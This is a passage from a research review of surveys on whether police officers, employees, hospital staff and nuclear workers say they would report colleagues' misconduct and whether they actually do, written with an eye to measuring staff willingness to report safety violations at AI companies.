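Ede and Legosz offer three possible explanations: more emphasis on ethics in academy training, more rigorous recruitment after a review published in 1998, and a wider cultural change as the police commissioner kept stressing ethical conduct. The recruitment review came too late to explain any rise before 1998. All three explanations assume that the constables' attitudes changed. But people also learn from ethics training which answers their instructors want, so the constables' answers may have changed without their attitudes changing. Ede and Legosz don't discuss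 this possibility. It is plausible because the constables filled in the questionnaire in class at the police academy, for a body that might one day investigate them. They didn't have to give their names, but anonymity doesn't rule out social desirability bias.

The Commission's records of complaints that police made about other officers might have helped to decide between these explanations. Ede and Legosz mention using these records as a separate indicator of conditions in the service, but they don't compare them with the survey trend in stated willingness to report. A rise in these complaints would have been evidence of a real change in reporting, though more misconduct, or stricter enforcement of officers' legal duty to report it, could also have caused a rise.

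### Theft and lesser breaches in Britain

For *Police ethics and integrity*, Westmarland and Rowe (2018) gave the 11 original scenarios to 520 officers in three British forces in 2011 and found that they treated theft very differently from other misconduct. Almost all thought it serious to keep the cash from a lost wallet, and between 80% and 95%, depending on the force, would definitely report it. Officers rated covering up for a drunk colleague 4.74 out of 5 for seriousness on average, but in one force fewer than half would definitely report it. Westmarland and Rowe also found no clear link between how much harm an act could do and how serious officers thought it was.

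Westmarland and Conway (2020), in *Police ethics and integrity*, surveyed 1,509 officers and civilian staff in one large force, mainly in the three months from December 2016. They wrote most of their ten scenarios with the force's professional standards department, which had dealt with similar cases. In one scenario, an officer took cash worth a day's pay from a suspect's drawer; 97% of respondents thought this very serious and 95% were highly likely to report it. In a milder one, an officer exchanged a watch at a shop, found at home that the assistant had left both watches in the bag, and kept the extra one; 63% thought this very serious and 46% were highly likely to report it.

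Another scenario involved a sympathetic motive. A staff member's friend fears that her daughter's new boyfriend is violent, so the staff member agrees to look him up in police records. Of those surveyed, 83% considered this very serious, but only 69% were highly likely to report it. That gap is 14 percentage points, compared with less than three for the stolen cash. The missing test scores case is more like this one than like a theft, so a survey at an AI company that relied on blatant cases would probably overestimate staff's willingness to report ordinary ones.

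Westmarland and Conway also asked how people would feel about working closely with an officer whose report had led to a colleague losing his job. About 70% (1,057 people) ticked "no reservations", but 269 of them also ticked another answer. The other options included being on their guard around the officer and having trouble trusting him. The researchers attribute the multiple answers to mixed feelings rather than dishonesty. They might have missed these mixed feelings if they had allowed only one answer.

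Neither survey can show how typical its respondents were. Westmarland and Rowe got back 41% of the questionnaires they sent to the small rural force but only 14% and 7% from the other two, and they couldn't tell how many of the questionnaires had reached an officer. Officers in the rural force were also generally the most willing to report. They may really have been more willing, or the low response rates elsewhere may have distorted the comparison.

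### Supervisors, newer officers and differences within a force

Westmarland and Rowe found that supervisors in their three British forces were more willing than other officers to report in most scenarios, especially minor ones. In Force 1, 57% of supervisors and 17% of other officers said they would report a colleague's off-duty business. The gap was smaller in Force 2 (39% and 31%). For the theft of the watch, supervisors and other officers did not differ significantly.

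Length of service mattered too, as the answers about officers who punch a captured suspect show:

| Years as an officer | Force 1: would report | Force 2: would report | Force 3: would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 59% | 48% | 88% |
| 6–15 | 65% | 62% | 86% |
| More than 15 | 81% | 79% | 82% |

In Forces 1 and 2, the newest officers were the least willing to report. This surprised Westmarland and Rowe, who had expected long service to make officers cynical. Senior officers in Force 3 were not surprised, and said that experienced officers know the rules and whom to tell, while newer ones worry about challenging people above them. Rank may explain part of the pattern, because supervisors have usually served longer and these figures don't separate rank from length of service.

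The British figures seem to conflict with those from Queensland, where recruits were the most willing to report. However, the Queensland recruits were still at the academy and had not yet worked with the colleagues they would be reporting. Willingness could fall sharply in the first months of the job and recover over the following decades, but only a survey that followed the same officers through their careers could show this.

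In the United States, supervisors and line officers also answered differently in a 2013–14 survey of 604 officers in 11 agencies. *Does discipline fairness matter for the police code of silence?* (2016), an analysis of that survey, reports that their answers were most similar for the most serious cases. Company managers who assume their staff would answer as they do may therefore be most mistaken about minor and moderate violations.

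Officers in the same force also differ for reasons other than rank. *Expanding the measurement of police integrity* examined this variation using answers from 499 officers in Philadelphia. An average can hide such differences. In 2018 and 2019, Kutnjak Ivković, Maskály and colleagues surveyed 148 officers in one city force in the southern United States and asked, among other things, whether they would report a colleague who accepted gifts. On the usual five-point scale, the answers from least to most willing were 31%, 20%, 14%, 18% and 17%. The average is about 2.7, near the middle of the scale, but only 14% of the officers chose the middle.

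The share of officers who would keep quiet about the gifts depends on how researchers classify the same answers. In their summary table, Kutnjak Ivković, Maskály and colleagues count the middle answer as silence, which puts the share at 65%. It is 51% under the rule that Klockars and colleagues used in the 1990s, which counts only the two lowest answers.

### What predicts own willingness

In *Decoding the Code of Silence*, Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock (2018) used the 2013–14 survey to compare possible reasons for silence. The 604 officers, who worked in the Midwest and on the East Coast, read 11 scenarios and answered the usual seven questions about each. The researchers then estimated how strongly each answer was associated with reluctance to report, holding the other answers constant.

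The main factor in officers' reluctance to report was the belief that other officers would not report. Officers were also more reluctant if they considered the misconduct less serious, expected milder discipline or were less familiar with the rules. The effect of familiarity is less certain, because in the 2022 book by Kutnjak Ivković, Maskály and colleagues, knowledge of the rules mattered in about half the scenarios, but its effect disappeared once the analysis included the other organizational factors.

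Harsher discipline is not always associated with more reporting. In *Does discipline fairness matter for the police code of silence?*, officers who thought the likely discipline too harsh were more inclined to stay silent than those who thought it fair, while officers who thought it too lenient did not differ from those who thought it fair. This supports the suspicion, from the 30-agency survey, that some officers keep quiet to protect colleagues from punishment they consider excessive. The discipline-fairness survey was online, and fewer officers responded than is usual for paper surveys.

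The results were similar for the 148 officers in the southern city. Perceived peer silence had a large effect in all 12 scenarios, with odds ratios from 13 for accepting gifts to 173 for shooting a suspect in the back. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If officers who expect colleagues to report have a 20% chance of staying silent themselves, their odds of silence are 0.25. With an odds ratio of 13, officers who expect colleagues to stay silent have odds of 3.25, or a chance of about 76%. The figure of 173 is weak evidence because at most about 16 of the 148 officers said anything other than that they would definitely report the shooting.

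Expected discipline had less consistent effects among these officers. Those who expected no discipline for a theft were more likely to keep quiet about it than those who expected a moderate penalty. But when a supervisor failed to stop a beating, officers who expected dismissal were more likely to keep quiet. Personal characteristics matter less in this research. In their review of earlier studies, Kutnjak Ivković, Maskály and colleagues found that supervisors were usually more willing to report, that length of service usually made no difference once researchers controlled for other factors, and that gender made no difference in the few studies that included it.

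### Do officers follow their colleagues or project onto them?

An obvious explanation for the link with perceived peer willingness is that officers who expect everyone else to keep quiet can expect trouble for speaking up, so they keep quiet too. In *A comparative study of the police code of silence*, Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and colleagues (2020) again found that perceived peer silence was the key variable. They advised police leaders to change officers' perceptions of their peers, and perhaps the peer culture itself.

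The cause could also run the other way, because people often assume that others think as they do. An officer who is reluctant to report a friend may conclude that most officers would be too. This projection can produce a strong correlation even if colleagues have no influence. In a hypothetical force of 100 officers, 40 would stay silent and 60 would report, all without being influenced by colleagues. If 32 of the silent 40 assume that most colleagues would also stay silent, and only 12 of the other 60 assume this, the odds ratio is (32 ÷ 12) ÷ (8 ÷ 48) = 16, which is higher than the 13 for accepting gifts.

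The survey of the southern city gives some reason to suspect projection. All 148 officers estimated what most officers in the same force would do, so each scenario had only one correct answer. Their estimates can differ because they know different parts of the force or because they are guessing from their own feelings. A mistaken belief about colleagues can still influence behaviour, since an officer who wrongly expects to be shunned for reporting has the same reason to keep quiet as one who is right.

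The questionnaire may add to the correlation because officers answer the question about themselves and the one about their colleagues one after the other, on the same scale. Some may try to give consistent answers, or may excuse their own silence by saying their colleagues would stay silent too.

The Australian study *The code of silence and ethical perceptions* (Porter and Prenzler, 2016) tested a version of this last idea, using 845 officers' answers to 11 scenarios. In the five cases that officers were least likely to report, a substantial minority would not report conduct that they knew to be against policy. These non-reporters knew that they were less willing to report than their colleagues, although Porter and Prenzler had predicted that they would justify themselves by believing that other officers were even less ethical. But they thought that their colleagues shared their view of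 how serious the cases were, when the others considered them significantly more serious.

This result fits neither explanation neatly. The non-reporters would not have seen themselves as less willing than others if they had simply projected their own reluctance, and they would have been more inclined to report if they had simply followed the perceived norm. They do seem to have projected their views of seriousness. Across the whole sample, the usual correlation still held, with officers who believed that others would report being less likely to be non-reporters. For the non-reporters, accurate information about how seriously colleagues regard an offence might do more good than assurances that colleagues would report it.

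Some researchers have deliberately relied on projection. The Ombudsman of Western Australia's *Reporting Police Misconduct* (2001) describes a survey that asked only what the "average" officer would do, because earlier work by one of its designers had suggested that people answer more honestly about others than about themselves. Of the 1,500 officers who received it, 342 replied. Inventing evidence against a rape suspect was the only one of ten scenarios that a majority (56%) expected the average officer to report. For an officer punching an arrested youth in the kidneys, the figure was 23%.

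If the designers were right, respondents who answer about their colleagues are partly answering, more frankly, about themselves. This supports using perceived peer willingness as a rough check on exaggeration, as in the comparison of Agency 2 and Agency 23. But it undermines the claim that perceived peer willingness explains respondents' own willingness, because the two questions would partly measure the same thing. A researcher who treats perceived peer willingness as both a more honest measure of respondents' own willingness and a cause of it needs evidence from outside the questionnaire.

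Researchers could get such evidence by replacing each officer's guess about colleagues with what those colleagues said about themselves. If officers in teams that are more willing to report are themselves more willing, regardless of their guesses, projection cannot be the reason, though shared training or a shared supervisor might be. An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a force how many colleagues had said they would report each case, then ask everyone again some months later. If the informed half became more willing, their beliefs about colleagues would have influenced their own stated intentions.

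## Do people who say they would report actually do so? Studies since 2005

Even that experiment would measure only what officers say they would do. Most research on whether people follow through comes from other workplaces and is known as whistleblowing research. In this field, "whistleblowing" means any report of wrongdoing to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organization.

### Different predictors for intention and action

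Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, carried out a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people. Some studies had asked people what they would do about wrongdoing, and others had looked at what people had done. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to intentions than to actions, and some factors predicted only one of the two.

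People who faced a threat of retaliation had weaker intentions to report, but the threat was unrelated to whether they had actually reported. Job satisfaction was related to actual reporting (a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) but not to intention (−0.01). Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that women and longer-serving employees were also more likely to have reported, and that the results for intention differed for both groups. Older employees had stronger intentions to report, but the meta-analysis had too few studies to check whether they acted on them. A senior job and a workplace climate that favoured reporting were associated with both stronger intentions and actual reporting.

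Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, give a good reason to interpret these results cautiously. Scenario studies usually measure the possible causes of reporting before people give their answer, while studies of real cases measure them after people have reported or kept quiet, when the experience may have changed their views. An employee who was punished for reporting will now think retaliation likely, whatever she expected at the time. So the results may not mean that a company could raise its survey scores by reassuring staff about retaliation and receive no more reports than before.

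In a 1984 American study that Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran included, Marcia Miceli and Janet Near found that employees who had reported wrongdoing outside their organization perceived the highest risk of retaliation, followed by those who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet, those who had reported it internally, and those who had seen none. The first group may have perceived a high risk because they had experienced retaliation, and the second may have kept quiet because they feared it. Comparing everyone who reported with everyone who didn't would hide both effects.

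Only two studies in the meta-analysis measured intention and action in the same people, and the average correlation was 0.05, close to zero. In one of them, researchers asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who took or gave away french fries, and whether they had done so in the past year. The correlation was 0.18. But the study compared future intentions with past actions, so a worker who had reported a colleague, suffered for it and resolved never to do it again would lower the correlation. In a later study, bank employees with previous experience of whistleblowing did express weaker intentions to report.

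Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no study that had recorded people's intentions first and their reporting afterwards. Among 40 publications that had cited the meta-analysis by August 2012, they found none that linked intentions to reporting. Only one of the 40, a study of police by Gary Rothwell and Norman Baldwin, measured both. It found that a friendly team climate helped explain officers' willingness to report but not how often they had reported. Supervisors were more willing to report and had reported more often. The figure of 0.05 is therefore poor evidence that intentions don't matter, though there was also no good evidence that they do.

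Reviewers disagree on which studies measure intention. In a 1991 experiment by Miceli, Near and a colleague, students saw a research assistant apparently do something wrong, and the researchers later asked the students whether anyone had told them to do anything objectionable. Bjørkelo and Bye list this as a measure of intention, but Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, treat it as a field experiment on actual whistleblowing.

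### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

Surveys of US federal employees include many more real cases. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares the Board's 1992 and 2010 surveys and finds that a smaller share of employees perceived any wrongdoing in 2010. Dungan and colleagues analysed the 2010 answers, which came from 42,020 people, 58% of those invited.

In that survey, 3,770 employees said they had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Of these, 1,764 (47%) had told someone with the power to act, usually a manager, and 1,312 (35%) had told nobody. Another 601 had told only family, friends, co-workers or someone they didn't identify, and the researchers left them out. Some of these 601 may have confronted the person responsible, which would be peer intervention.

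The survey also asked people how likely they would be to report six kinds of wrongdoer, from a co-worker to a political appointee. Dungan and colleagues could therefore look for predictors of both stated intention and past reporting among the same witnesses. The table lists the factors that had a statistically significant link with stated intention, past reporting or both, after controlling for the other factors.

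| Factor | Stated likelihood of reporting | Having reported a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for people outside one's own group | Higher | Higher |
| Concern about harming colleagues or the organization | Lower | Lower |
| Understanding what the agencies that receive reports do | Higher | Higher |
| Fear of reprisal | Lower | No clear link |
| Importance of pay, promotion and other job benefits | Higher | No clear link |
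| Doubts about the proof or seriousness of the wrongdoing | No clear link | Lower |
| Importance of anonymity and protection from reprisal | No clear link | Lower |
| Belief that the organization treats people fairly | No clear link | Higher |

The first two factors, which Dungan and colleagues call moral concerns, predicted both, but their effects on action were modest. Each extra point of concern for others, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.32. Among witnesses who had either reported or told nobody, 57% had reported, and one more point would raise that to about 64%. The effect of loyalty became statistically marginal when the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was.

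Fear of reprisal again predicted people's intention to report but not whether they had reported. Reprisals may still deter people, because employees who cared more about anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported, and their concern may have reflected much of the same fear. The timing problem also remains, since the survey asked about people's present concerns and about decisions they had made up to a year earlier. Someone who has already reported a colleague may also come to see herself as a person who stands up for others.

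Dungan and colleagues ran a second study with 150 people who thought they were answering a general workplace survey. According to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, the results were similar, but participants had expected organizational factors to matter much more than they did, and had misjudged the importance of loyalty and concern for others. People may therefore be unreliable at predicting why they would report, as well as whether they would.

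The federal data provide little evidence about safety in particular. About 60% of the witnesses described waste as the most serious problem they had seen, and only 4%, roughly 150 people, described a danger to public health or safety. The researchers also did not check anyone's account against an actual report.

### How large is the gap?

Oelrich compared real and imagined cases in one survey of 1,416 employees of companies with at least 100 staff in China, Germany and Russia. Nearly a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the others to imagine such a case and rate how likely they would be to report it, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely").

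The imagined cases averaged 3.35. For the real ones, Oelrich scored "no" as 1 and "yes" as 5, and the average was 2.70. If *p* is the share who reported, then 1 + 4*p* = 2.70, so about 42% had reported. Converting the imagined answers to a percentage requires an assumption. If each step on the scale stood for 25 percentage points, 3.35 would mean that 59% would report, a gap of about 17 points. The gap would change if "rather likely" meant something other than a 75% chance.

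Oelrich concludes that the same factors influence real and imagined decisions but that people underestimate how strong the effects will be. In his main analysis, each extra point of fear lowered the score by 0.32 in real cases and 0.08 in imagined ones. Compliance measures, such as training and a code of conduct, raised it by 0.59 in real cases and 0.30 in imagined ones. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because real answers could only be 1 or 5 and so varied more. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the answers (1.98 for real cases and 1.14 for imagined ones) gives −0.16 and −0.07 for fear, and 0.30 and 0.26 for compliance measures. After this adjustment, fear still appears to matter about twice as much in real cases, but the effect of compliance measures is almost the same in both.

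This contradicts both the meta-analysis and the federal survey, where fear predicted only the intention to report. The difference may come from the wording, since Oelrich asked people what they had feared in a particular case, while the federal survey asked what would worry them if they saw wrongdoing. Oelrich's question is closer to the actual decision, but people who kept quiet have a reason to remember being afraid, because fear excuses their silence better than indifference does.

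An experiment by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange, published in 2012, gave every participant the same real opportunity to report, and only 9.4% blew the whistle. Dungan and colleagues cite it as evidence that people overstate their intentions. The percentage is far below the 42% and 47% in the workplace surveys, but those surveys counted only people who had already recognized something as wrong, and relied on them to say whether they had reported it.

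Other experimental evidence is more favourable to stated intentions. Dungan and colleagues had found in earlier work that people who valued fairness more highly relative to loyalty were more willing to blow the whistle. When they encouraged some users of an online marketplace to endorse fairness over loyalty, actual whistleblowing increased. In this case at least, a factor associated with stated willingness to report also affected actual reporting.

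### Why people might not do what they said

Bjørkelo and Bye point out that real situations bring out fears, doubts and calculations that people may not have when they answer a questionnaire. In the case of the missing test scores, an engineer loses nothing by ticking "definitely yes" but might lose a friend or a promotion by reporting the researcher. In the 2010 survey, about a third of employees who believed they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or acts of reprisal, according to the Office of Special Counsel, a US agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

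The engineer in a survey also knows exactly what happened. At work, she might find four scores in a log but only one in the file, and be unable to tell whether the researcher hid the other three or discarded them because the test was faulty. Klockars and colleagues deliberately removed this kind of ambiguity from the police scenarios. The federal results suggest that it matters, because doubts about proof and seriousness were linked to silence in real cases but not to stated intentions. Co-workers can add to the doubt by dismissing a concern. The Psychologist, summarizing a 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues, recommends countering this "chilling effect" and teaching staff what counts as sufficient evidence.

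The engineer also has no personal tie to the researcher in a scenario, whereas a real colleague might have helped her through her first month, so loyalty may carry less weight in the survey than it would at work. The evidence is mixed, however. The 2005 meta-analysis unexpectedly found that people expressed stronger intentions to report when they were closer to the wrongdoer. Perhaps they felt more responsible or thought they would have better evidence. They may also have underestimated how hard reporting would be.

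Finally, a respondent decides in a few seconds, but a real report can take weeks. The engineer might first check the logs, then speak to the researcher, consult a colleague, and wait until the release is over. If she has a 90% chance of going ahead at each of these four points, her chance of reporting is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Bjørkelo and Bye note that nobody knows how stable intentions to report are over such a period. They may last for months in someone who is only waiting for the right moment, or change quickly when a job is at risk.

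All of these mechanisms would make people report less than they say they would, but some people could report more. Bjørkelo and Bye mention whistleblowers who felt they had no choice but to act. A short invented case is unlikely to produce that feeling, so some people who tick "probably not" may report a real violation.

### Comparing answers with hiring decisions and votes

Researchers in other fields have tested people on nearly the same decision in a survey and in real life, which whistleblowing researchers can rarely do. Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* (2005) describes how Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian did this with employers in Milwaukee. They sent male students with invented résumés to apply for 350 entry-level jobs. Half of the applicants were white and half black, and some of the résumés showed a drug conviction. Several months later,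 the same employers answered a telephone survey.

In the survey, more than 60% of employers rated themselves at least somewhat likely to hire a man with a drug conviction, whether the interviewer described him as white or black. In the earlier field test, these employers had called back or offered a job to 17% of the white applicants with a conviction and 5% of the black ones. The survey and field test rates are not quite comparable, because the survey asked about hiring and the field test measured callbacks. Real applicants also face competition, and an employer willing to hire any of 20 people may call only three. Competition could explain why the callback rates were far below 60%, but it doesn't explain why employers who expressed no racial preference called back white applicants at more than three times the rate of black applicants.

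Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, tried to match the survey more closely to the real decision. They sent 3,002 invented applications for real apprenticeships in Germany and recorded the replies. Eight weeks later, they showed the same employers almost identical profiles and asked whom they would invite. Employers had invited 54% of the applicants and said they would invite 59%. Applicants with Turkish names had been seven percentage points less likely to get an invitation, but this penalty did not appear in the survey.

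Employers' unwillingness to admit to discrimination does not seem to fully explain the mismatch, because the survey also mispredicted the effect of education, a much less sensitive matter. Applicants who had left university without a degree did slightly better than other school leavers when they applied for real (by 2.8 points, which could be chance), but five points worse in the survey. The survey was no more accurate among employers who were less prone to giving socially desirable answers or who spent longer on it. Only 480 employers completed it, 16% of those approached, but the mismatch remained when Forster and Neugebauer counted only those employers' real replies.

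Swiss voters' answers were much closer to their behaviour. Until 2003, some municipalities held secret ballots on individual immigrants' citizenship applications, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In 2014, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto gave similar descriptions to 1,979 citizens in the same municipalities (*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, 2015). In the real votes, origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

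Hainmueller and colleagues tested several formats. The best showed two applicants side by side in a table and let respondents accept or reject each. It reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, and its estimates for 21 characteristics differed from the real effects by an average of two percentage points. The format most like the leaflet, a short text about one applicant at a time, did much worse and showed no statistically significant effect of origin. Respondents may have paid less attention to the single texts, since 72% of those who read them accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw the paired tables. A separate test on students and university staff, who were not typical of the voters, was the least accurate.

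The police questionnaire also presents one short text at a time, so these results are a reason to consider asking people to compare cases. They also suggest that a survey design that predicts one decision well may not predict another. Voting in secret has almost no personal consequences for the voter, much like answering a survey. Forster and Neugebauer speculate that surveys predict such decisions better than those with greater personal consequences, such as inviting someone to an interview. Reporting a colleague surely has greater personal consequences too.

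### Wrong levels and wrong rankings

Even the best Swiss format predicted that voters would reject 21% of the applicants, when they had rejected 37%. But it correctly showed which characteristics counted most against an applicant. The German survey got the average nearly right but the differences wrong, and the Milwaukee survey got both wrong.

A company might not need the right level. If it wanted to know which teams were least willing to report safety violations, inflated answers could still put the teams in the correct order, provided that inflation was similar across teams. Suppose that everyone who would really report says so, and that some of the others falsely say they would. If *t* is the share of a team who would really report and *f* is the share of the rest who exaggerate, the share who say they would report is

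*s* = *t* + *f*(1 − *t*).

The table applies this to three invented teams.

| Team | Would really report | Say they would, if half of the rest exaggerate in every team | Say they would, if 10% (A), 50% (B) and 75% (C) of the rest exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 80% |

With equal exaggeration, every figure is too high and the differences shrink, but the order is right. Teams A and C appear to be 20 points apart when they are really 40 points apart, so a company would need about four times as many respondents to detect the difference with the same confidence. With unequal exaggeration, the order is reversed, and managers would send help to the team that needs it least.

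Exaggeration could easily differ between teams. Staff whose manager often talks about safety may feel more pressure to give the approved answer, even if the manager has not made them more willing to report. The same problem affects repeated surveys of one team, because training could raise *f* without changing *t*.

Oelrich's survey may have ranked two countries wrongly. Russian employees who imagined a case expressed weaker intentions to report it than German ones, by a third of a point on the five-point scale, but he found no significant difference between countries in whether people had reported real cases. If the real rates were equal, the survey answers would have made Russian employees look less willing than they were. But the analysis included only 215 real decisions across three countries and could easily have missed a difference of that size.

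Large differences between groups in stated willingness to report are more reliable than small ones, because they can mislead only if some groups exaggerate much more than others. On a scale from 1 to 5, officers' stated willingness to report a bribe themselves was 1.65 points higher in Agency 2 than in Agency 23. Officers in Agency 2 could actually be less willing only if they exaggerated by over 1.65 points more than those in Agency 23. Most differences between teams in the same company would probably be much smaller.

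## Speak-up surveys in hospitals, nuclear plants, armies and aircraft makers

In hospitals, nuclear plants and aircraft companies, the typical violation is a skipped check, a rushed approval or a concealed problem. These violations are closer to the case of the missing test scores than police bribery and theft are. Armies are a more extreme setting, because soldiers depend on their comrades for their lives and the wrongdoing can be a killing.

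### Hospitals

Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, surveyed 1,013 people who care for cancer patients in Switzerland, most of them nurses. About 65% of those invited took part. Each read four cases in which a colleague makes a mistake or breaks a safety rule and somebody has to step in at once to protect the patient. Respondents rated, on scales from 1 to 7, the possible harm, how uncomfortable they would feel speaking up, how hard it would be to decide what to do, and how likely they would be to speak up by word or gesture. Speaking up here means intervening with a colleague, so the results can't be compared directly with police officers' willingness to report.

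The researchers varied the details of each case, as Martin had done with the Illinois police, and assigned the versions at random. Three details in each case had two possible forms. In the hand hygiene case, the colleague who forgot to disinfect was a doctor or a nurse, few or many other staff were present, and the patient was or wasn't paying attention. That makes 2³ = 8 versions of each case, or 32 across the four cases, and each respondent read one version of each case. Only about 127 people read any one version, but about half the sample read about a doctor and half about a nurse. The other two details were spread evenly over both halves, so a difference between the halves' answers must come from the colleague's profession or from chance.

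The table counts anyone who chose 5, 6 or 7 as willing to speak up.

| Case | Possible harm (average, 1–7) | Would speak up | Lowest and highest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior doctor signs a faulty prescription | 5.67 | 89% | 74%–96% |
| A colleague forgets to disinfect their hands | 5.68 | 68% | 45%–81% |
| A nurse breaks a safety rule while preparing medication | 5.79 | 90% | 82%–94% |
| A doctor breaks a safety rule during a lumbar puncture | 5.60 | 79% | 59%–92% |

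Respondents thought the four cases were about equally dangerous, but they were much less willing to speak up about a colleague's unwashed hands than about the other three, and they found that case the most uncomfortable to raise. Within each case, changing the details moved the share of respondents who would speak up by 12 to 36 percentage points.

Respondents were less willing to challenge a senior doctor than a junior one over the lumbar puncture (by 0.33 points on the seven-point scale), but a nurse's seniority made no clear difference in the medication case. They were 0.37 points less willing to question the prescription when other staff were present. Other staff had no clear effect in the hygiene case, but an attentive patient lowered willingness to speak up by 0.28 points. Willingness also fell by 0.28 points if colleagues had already discussed the same breach of the medication rule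 without result.

When the faulty prescription was for a more dangerous drug, willingness to speak up rose by 0.19 points, with respondents' own ratings of harm held constant. But the more dangerous drug also raised those ratings, from 4.8 to 6.4, and each extra point of rated harm came with 0.18 points more willingness. The total effect of risk was therefore nearer 0.19 + (1.6 × 0.18), or about 0.48.

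Managers were more willing to speak up than other staff, although both groups rated the harm similarly. This difference in willingness disappeared once Schwappach and Gehring controlled for discomfort, difficulty and other factors. Respondents' answers to different cases correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31), so a nurse who would question a prescription might well say nothing about hand hygiene.

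Later studies found similar obstacles. In *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital* (2019), students who read the hand hygiene case rated their likelihood of speaking up at 2.3 out of 7, compared with 5.1 among the cancer staff. Students who had spoken up in the past gave higher ratings, and those who had kept quiet gave lower ones. This suggests the ratings had some connection with behaviour, but the students reported both in the same questionnaire. In *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* (2022), staff most often named ineffectiveness as a barrier (38%), followed by the presence of patients (26%) and a colleague's unpredictable reaction (25%).

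Schwappach and Gehring acknowledge that they don't know whether their respondents would do what they said. Other hospital studies have tried to measure behaviour more directly. Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019), in *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, collected 817 questionnaires that asked staff how often they had had safety concerns, raised them and held back. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (2023) lists a study in which Lemke and colleagues watched 49 Swiss anaesthesia staff during simulations. AI companies could also ask staff directly about concerns they had kept to themselves, though the answers might be more sensitive than opinions about a fictional researcher.

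### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects nuclear plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". Joe and Blackwood (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, define this as one that encourages employees to raise safety concerns with managers and the NRC without fear of harassment, intimidation, retaliation or discrimination. The NRC calls the opposite a "chilled work environment", in which a group of employees believes raising concerns is unwelcome.

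Nuclear plants typically assess their safety culture every two years. The questionnaires generally ask people how far they agree with statements about their workplace, and don't use scenarios. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) gave one to staff at 63 US sites, 97% of those operating, in the summer of 2010. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, 48% of whom responded, and analysed 2,876 sets of answers. Six of the 60 statements in the final version were about willingness to raise concerns, such as not being afraid to report one's own mistakes to a supervisor.

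Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average scores with its number of allegations, which are complaints to the NRC about safety or misconduct that the NRC has not yet confirmed. Sites with higher scores for willingness to raise concerns had fewer allegations the following year (a correlation of −0.38). The same-year correlation was only −0.16, which could be chance. A negative correlation makes sense if people who can get a problem fixed inside the plant have less need to go to the regulator. It also means that a company can't treat a high score for internal reporting as a sign that staff would be willing to report outside the company.

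The survey's three statements about personal responsibility for safety, including the duty to raise concerns, were much less informative. Average agreement was 6.54 out of 7. The scores had little relation to most measures of plant performance and no statistically significant relation to allegations. Almost everyone accepts the duty in principle, just as officers in Agency 23 agreed that bribery was serious.

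Survey results from the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee can be compared with what employees later told the regulator. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), had a specialist firm, Synergy, survey staff in 2009, 2011 and 2013. Consultants who reviewed the results for the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017) found that scores for safety culture and for the environment for raising concerns fell across the three surveys. By 2013 both were in the lowest tenth of the industry. Staff also wrote 1,203 comments, 82% of them negative. Of the 52 directly about the environment for raising concerns, 14 were about retaliation and 11 about fear of it.

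TVA drew up a corrective plan, but the consultants found that it hadn't produced the necessary changes. In 2015, TVA used a different survey firm, which had no trend data on the nuclear industry. TVA concluded from the firm's survey that its plants were doing better than industry norms, but the consultants found no industry norm in the results to support this. Even the new survey showed Watts Bar well behind TVA's other two plants.

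In December 2015, someone at TVA's Watts Bar nuclear plant complained to the NRC about the environment for raising safety issues. The NRC concluded that operators did not feel free to raise concerns because they feared retaliation, and in March 2016 it sent TVA a letter titled *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*. During 2016 the NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar, more than about any other US plant. TVA's Sequoyah plant came second with 18, and no plant outside TVA had more than 12. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *TVA's Nuclear Allegators* puts the Watts Bar figure at 31, which is still the highest.

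The number of these allegations does not show how much retaliation occurred. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, slightly fewer than half of all reactor allegations concern discrimination or a chilled environment. Complaints of retaliation are also hard to prove. By the time of the NRC's *Allegation Program 2020 Annual Trends Report*, staff had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns raised that year, though about 30% of those that warranted investigation were still open. The letter of March 2016 may also have encouraged people at Watts Bar to come forward.

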